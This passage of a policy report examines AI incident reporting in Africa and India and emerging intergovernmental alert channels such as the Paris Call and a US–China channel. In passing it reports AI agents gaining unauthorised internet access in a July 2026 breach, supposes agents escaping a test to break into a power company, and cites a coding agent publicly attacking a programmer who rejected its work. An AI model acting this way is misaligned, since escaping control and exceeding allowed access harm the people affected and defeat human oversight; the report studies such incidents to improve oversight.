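Nigeria's bill is further from a reporting system. Schwab and colleagues found that it would require providers to assess risks, a regulator to accredit AI auditors, and the minister to publish an annual compliance report. It contains no duty to report serious incidents, so if an auditor found a dangerous fault, the company would not have to tell anyone. The researchers found no provisions on any of their four subjects in South Africa.

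### What the African Union could add

The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy is not a treaty, so it can't oblige members to report AI incidents to the Union or to each other. Tombe and Kilungu consider it a good starting point but argue that it needs strong national institutions, and they recommend that each country set up a way to oversee AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists only a handful of countries with meaningful activity on AI safety so far: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa.

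Both that paper and Orembo propose a shared African institute to study and test AI systems. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, argues that 54 countries with very different resources can't each build one. She gives no estimate of the cost. The institute would make incident reports more useful, though it would not automatically collect them. If a clinic in Kisumu reported a bad translation, the institute could try to reproduce it, check whether other models made the same mistake, and tell every member which products to avoid. The African Union already coordinates similar work on medicines through AU-3S and on outbreaks through Africa CDC.

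### India's route through existing regulators

India also has no general AI law, but it has gone further in using its existing regulators. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) sets out how those regulators could handle AI incident reporting for telephone and internet companies. Agarwal works for India's telecommunications department, and so knows the system well but may also be inclined to favour it.

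Telecoms companies use AI to manage traffic, share out radio frequencies and block spam. India's existing laws require them to report cyberattacks and leaks of personal data. Those requirements don't cover a spam filter that blocks genuine messages, or a network program that gradually gives some neighbourhoods worse service. Most of these failures would probably fall below the EU's reporting threshold too.

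Agarwal and Nene therefore define a telecommunications AI incident as an event, deliberate or accidental, in which an AI system in a network leads to any of the following:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of the service
- unauthorised access to the network or its data, or misuse of them
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
- harm to people, property or the environment

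Companies would have to report high-risk failures in a standard format to an existing government body, which would manage the data. The government already licenses these companies, so it knows who they are and has power over them. It also wouldn't need to wait for parliament to agree on a general AI law.

The definition is very broad. An "unpredictable outcome" could happen every minute in a network with a billion subscribers, so what gets reported would depend mostly on the threshold for a high-risk failure. A telecoms company may also be unable to report why its software failed, because the vendor developed the model. And a telecoms regulator wouldn't learn that the same model had failed in a bank.

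India's other channels have similar limits. CERT-In, the national emergency response team, has named AI-assisted attacks among the events organisations must report within six hours. In 2025, a central bank committee proposed AI incident reporting for financial firms. Rules from February 2026 require online platforms to report certain offences to the authorities or lose legal protection for what users post. Schwab and colleagues counted five reporting provisions in India, more than anywhere outside the EU. Of these, only the platform rules are binding law, and none applies to the company that developed the model.

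A national database could bring these reports together. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose one, but it was still a plan at the end of July 2026. Reporting to it would carry no threat of a penalty, and the central bank's committee likewise recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach". India is the only jurisdiction in the mapping that deliberately separates reporting from punishment, as the American aviation scheme does. That may not be enough to get incidents reported, since few American railways joined a similar scheme. The database would probably work better if the sector regulators had to copy their reports into it.

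### Three routes for a small regulator

A small country can build its own AI incident reporting system, add AI incidents to the reporting systems it already has, or join a regional hub. None of the African or Indian proposals includes a budget, so the staff numbers below are rough assumptions for a group of twenty countries.

| Route | Staff for twenty countries | Legal obstacle | Strongest objection |
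|---|---|---|---|
| Build its own system | 120, at six per country | It needs a new law | One country will have too few reports to see most patterns |
| Add AI to existing systems | 40, at two per country | Current laws cover only certain harms and companies | Other failures go unreported, and the reports stay scattered |
| Join a regional hub | 30, with ten at the hub and one contact in each country | Confidentiality rules may stop members from sending reports | The hub can analyse only what its members collect |

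Ten people could plausibly staff a hub, since eight staff at Africa CDC recorded 197 disease events in 2022. The comparison slightly overstates what the hub could do, though, because a single contact person in a country can't do much unless other regulators there also collect reports.

A country that sets up its own incident reporting system can choose which failures to cover and give people one place to complain. But the law needed to create it may never pass. Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2023 and Chile's since 2024, and Kenya's may have failed. Even if the law passes, a small country would have little power over a foreign provider.

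Governments can partly avoid both problems through their purchasing contracts. Japan's procurement guideline, which Schwab and colleagues include in their mapping, covers incident reporting by companies that supply generative AI to the government. A small country could put a similar clause in its contracts without a new law, and a foreign company that wanted the sale would have to accept it. The clause would cover only AI that the government buys, so it would not apply to a private bank's chatbot.

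Using existing regulators is the quickest way to set up AI incident reporting. Its main weakness is that each system keeps the reporting trigger legislators originally gave it. If an AI failure causes no data leak, service outage or suspicious transaction, there may be no duty to report it, however harmful it is. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has shown how to fix part of this. It told financial firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes through the channel they already used, and analysts can find those reports later. Other regulators could add questions to their forms about whether AI was involved and, if so, which product, model and language.

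Of the three, only a hub lets regulators see patterns across borders, but it can take a long time to set up. The African Medicines Agency began work six years after governments adopted its treaty. A hub might also depend on foreign donors, who could steer it towards the risks that worry them most.

Until a hub exists, a country could share its reports with a larger regulator. Schwab and colleagues describe Iradukunda's 2025 suggestion that a country record serious incidents under the same categories of harm as the EU's Code of Practice and send them to the AI Office. If the AI Office used its enforcement powers, the provider might fix the model everywhere. But the AI Office works for Europeans, so it would probably act on a dangerous chatbot that people also use in Europe but would have much less reason to pursue a translation error in Luo.

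For most small regulators, the sensible first step is to add AI incidents to the reporting systems they already have, because they can start with a few new questions on a form and a little training. They should agree on those questions with their neighbours from the start and get clear legal permission to share the answers. Regulators could then pool the reports if a hub opened, and until then two or three countries could compare them by email.

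## Alert channels between governments for serious AI incidents

Governments have begun agreeing to warn each other directly about the most serious AI incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control. In autumn 2026, these efforts produced a declaration, a channel between two countries and a proposal for a new board. A network of national testing bodies and an agreement among AI companies could also carry warnings. There is no public record of a government using any of these to warn another about an AI incident, although governments might well keep such a warning secret.

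### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration has two names. The French presidency published it as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Dutch officials as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It contains three commitments, on evaluating models, on accountability, and on sharing information about incidents. The wording of the third varies a good deal in strength:

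| Subject | What the text says | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing, reporting and early warning | Governments, researchers and developers "are committed to" them | A commitment with no details |
| Rapid alert systems | Deploying them "is essential" | An opinion, since nobody promises to deploy one |
| Shared classification of incidents, and timely information about serious ones | Signatories "recognize the value of" strengthening existing arrangements for this | An intention |
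| A new cooperation mechanism | Signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | An open question |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments "commit to offer" them | A definite promise |

Only the promise to whistleblowers is specific enough for an outsider to check in a year's time. Macron wrote that all participants had committed to sharing alerts better, which is more than the text supports.

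The text covers more events than the EU's or California's reporting duties. Besides "serious cyber and AI control incidents", it mentions "material precursor signals of serious harm". The unauthorised internet access that preceded the July 2026 breach would probably count as such a signal, but a hiring tool that rejects mothers probably would not.

According to the Dutch government's list, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed, as did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but ten companies, including Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury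 secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The missing governments matter because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, which partly makes up for the American government's absence because these companies could warn the nine governments themselves, but no Chinese developer is on either list.

A larger group, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, had gone further in September by calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris text cites earlier efforts of this kind as groundwork, but only raises the question of whether a mechanism would be useful.

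The Paris Call has no penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it can't be enforced, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also doesn't name a contact point, a deadline or a format for warnings. Computer emergency response teams share most of their warnings voluntarily, and that works fairly well where they know whom to call and how widely they may pass a message on. For warning each other, governments would probably find a list of nine telephone numbers staffed at night more useful than a penalty clause.

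### The channel between the United States and China

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, which probably made it easier to accept. By the end of Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI.

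The published agreement between the United States and China is one sentence long, and neither government's version defines an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The two sides presumably mean the same thing, since SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

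In November Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent reported an agreement, separate from the incident warnings, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

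The channel could still be very valuable when an AI incident looks like a deliberate attack by a government. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape a test and break into a Chinese power company. China might think the US government was attacking it, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Bessent described the talks as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such a channel needs only a few trusted officials and very few messages. It would be much less suited to collecting reports of ordinary product failures.

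Before a government can alert others, it also has to hear from its own developers. In the United States, California may pass reports to federal officials, but its law did not lead to a report on the July breach. China has required providers since 2023 to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but this rule mainly serves to control information. In a Future of Life Institute survey of large developers in late 2025, the Chinese company Z.ai said it had contacts in government agencies and a procedure for reaching them within 24 hours. If other developers lack such a procedure, officials in Washington or Beijing may have no incident information to share.

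### A proposed board, a testing network and a company agreement

Canada wants a permanent international body. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then raised the idea with G7 and G20 counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still telling reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026), so the board has no members yet.

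Solomon describes the board as evaluating models before release and does not mention incident alerts. The Financial Stability Board is still an encouraging precedent in one respect, because it produced FIRE, the common incident form for banks. It is less encouraging on speed and binding force, since authorities can ignore the form.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 with the EU and nine countries as members. Kenya was the only African member. The members work on how to test models, and the Paris Call gives the network a role in making test methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. The network isn't an alert system, but it could help after an alert. If Kenya reported that a model gave dangerous medical instructions in Swahili, testers in Japan or Canada could check whether the same model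 made similar mistakes in other languages.

AI companies have an agreement of their own through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They agreed to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security
- threats involving unauthorised access to advanced models or manipulation of them
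- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Within those limits, it could be the fastest of these arrangements because the companies can fix their own models without waiting for a government. A trick that gets around one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, so a warning from one company could protect the users of several.

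Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this happens. The Future of Life Institute found the agreement's implementation and use unclear, and saw no public evidence that xAI, the developer of Grok, systematically shared such information with other companies. Keeping an unfixed flaw secret is reasonable, but the companies could safely publish how many warnings they exchange each year.

### Which incidents should other governments hear about?

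None of these arrangements has a published threshold for sending an alert. Gomez and colleagues propose one, in the form of eight questions that an assessor asks in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is this?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model?
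4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level four or five on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other developers or countries share?

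The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. A yes to the third question is enough to escalate, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that such cases leave little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole chain of events. The rule is similar to the requirement that governments always report a short list of diseases to WHO. The July breach would have qualified under this rule as a loss of control, however little damage the agents did.

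The researchers tried the questions on ten cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users created sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users in several countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
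| A pro-Russian network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
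| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Most of these results are sensible, but two rest on weak reasoning. The Grok images and psychological harm cases escalated because the assessors combined many small incidents and judged the total to be severe. Yet Gomez and colleagues write that neither case reached level four in any single category of harm. Both scored three in several categories, and the method has no rule for adding these up, so a strict assessor could have stopped at the fifth question. The researchers think the severity scale needs to change because it has no good place for distress or loss of dignity.

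The Indian case shows a problem with the order of the questions. The assessors discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. But a warning is most useful in the first few days, when it is often still unknown whether a chatbot helped with a poison. The first question allows for different levels of certainty, so the simplest remedy would be to issue alerts on credible suspicion and require better evidence only for a coordinated response.

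Thresholds of this kind don't suit slow, continuous harms very well. If chatbots are harming some users in every country every week, the questions about crossing borders always have the same answer, so governments would either be on alert permanently or never receive an alert.

Some legal definitions are also hard to apply quickly. A developer can't easily tell overnight whether its model has infringed an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance are easier to apply because they include figures, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member states. Governments could agree on similar figures for AI. These would have to be lower for small countries, since a failure that affects 20,000 people is a national problem in Bahrain, though a minor one in Japan.

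The test covered only ten cases, and the same team wrote the questions, chose the cases and judged the answers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently, and they suggest exercises with officials and companies. An exercise would also have to settle who places the call and who answers it, which the eight questions leave open.

The test exposed two gaps in the data. The first is the familiar lack of data covering several companies' models, which the companies could supply if they first removed users' personal details. The second, which the Russian campaigns revealed, is harder to close. National intelligence services, investigative journalists and media auditors identified the campaigns, which left no recognisable trace in any developer's own records, so even complete openness among AI companies would not have been enough to detect them. This is discouraging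 for a small country, because intelligence is usually the information governments are least willing to share.

### What a country outside these groups receives

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | What a non-member can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Signed, with no alert system yet | Published test results, if the signatories keep their promise |
| US–China channel | Agreed, with no published procedure | Nothing, unless one of the two passes an alert on |
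| Technology Stability Board | A proposal | Nothing yet |
| Testing network | In operation, but not for alerts | Test methods that members publish |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In place since 2025, use unclear | Safer products, if companies act on each other's warnings |

The most useful item for non-members is the Paris signatories' first commitment, which does not concern alerts. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools. A regulator in a non-signatory country could then check a model's evaluation results before a ministry buys a product built on it.

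For actual warnings, a non-member still depends on what companies and other governments choose to make public, as ThaiCERT did in July. It may also hear through its national computer emergency response team. The Paris Call recommends building alert systems on existing cybersecurity arrangements, which already reach far more than nine countries. But these arrangements would be better suited to reports of escaped agents and stolen weights than to reports of a faulty translation.

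### Small trusted groups or open membership?

The strongest reason to keep a group small is that some alerts are dangerous if leaked. A message describing how to make a chatbot help with a weapon would be as useful to terrorists as to the people who have to fix the chatbot. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking such a message. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten members and about 85% with 190, at which point a sensible government would stop sending the message. Small groups also find it easier to agree on definitions, and their officials get to know each other.

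Open membership matters because some failures may appear only in countries outside a small group. The nine countries on the Dutch government's list have about 340 million people, or 4% of the world's population. The United States and China together have about 21%. These countries' share of AI use is certainly higher, but most of the world's languages, clinics and informal traders are outside both groups. If a model fails only in Luo or Bengali, neither group is likely to notice.

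Whether an alert channel can be limited to a few governments depends on the kind of incident. When a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, the developer is usually the first to know, and the developers are in a handful of countries. A small group that included those countries would miss little. Harm to users can appear first almost anywhere, and reports of it are rarely dangerous to share. A small group is therefore enough for most of the incidents that have the greatest need for secrecy, and there is no good reason to restrict reports of other incidents in the same way.

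A small group of countries could also keep a dangerous method to itself and send other countries only a description of the weakness and the models affected. Its members might keep putting off that warning, so a time limit like those on software vulnerability embargoes would help. For example, the group could be required to warn everyone after a fixed number of days unless a member gives a written reason for waiting.

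The rules for sending alerts can differ from the rules for receiving them. A regulator that has had no security vetting could submit alerts without receiving any, so it couldn't leak other governments' alerts. The Paris signatories or the United States and China could accept reports from any government, which would require a few staff to read them, and at least tell the sender whether anyone else had seen the same failure. Sierra Leone's signature and Kenya's place in the testing network suggest that countries without large developers can also join as members, and they can contribute evidence of failures that nobody else can observe.
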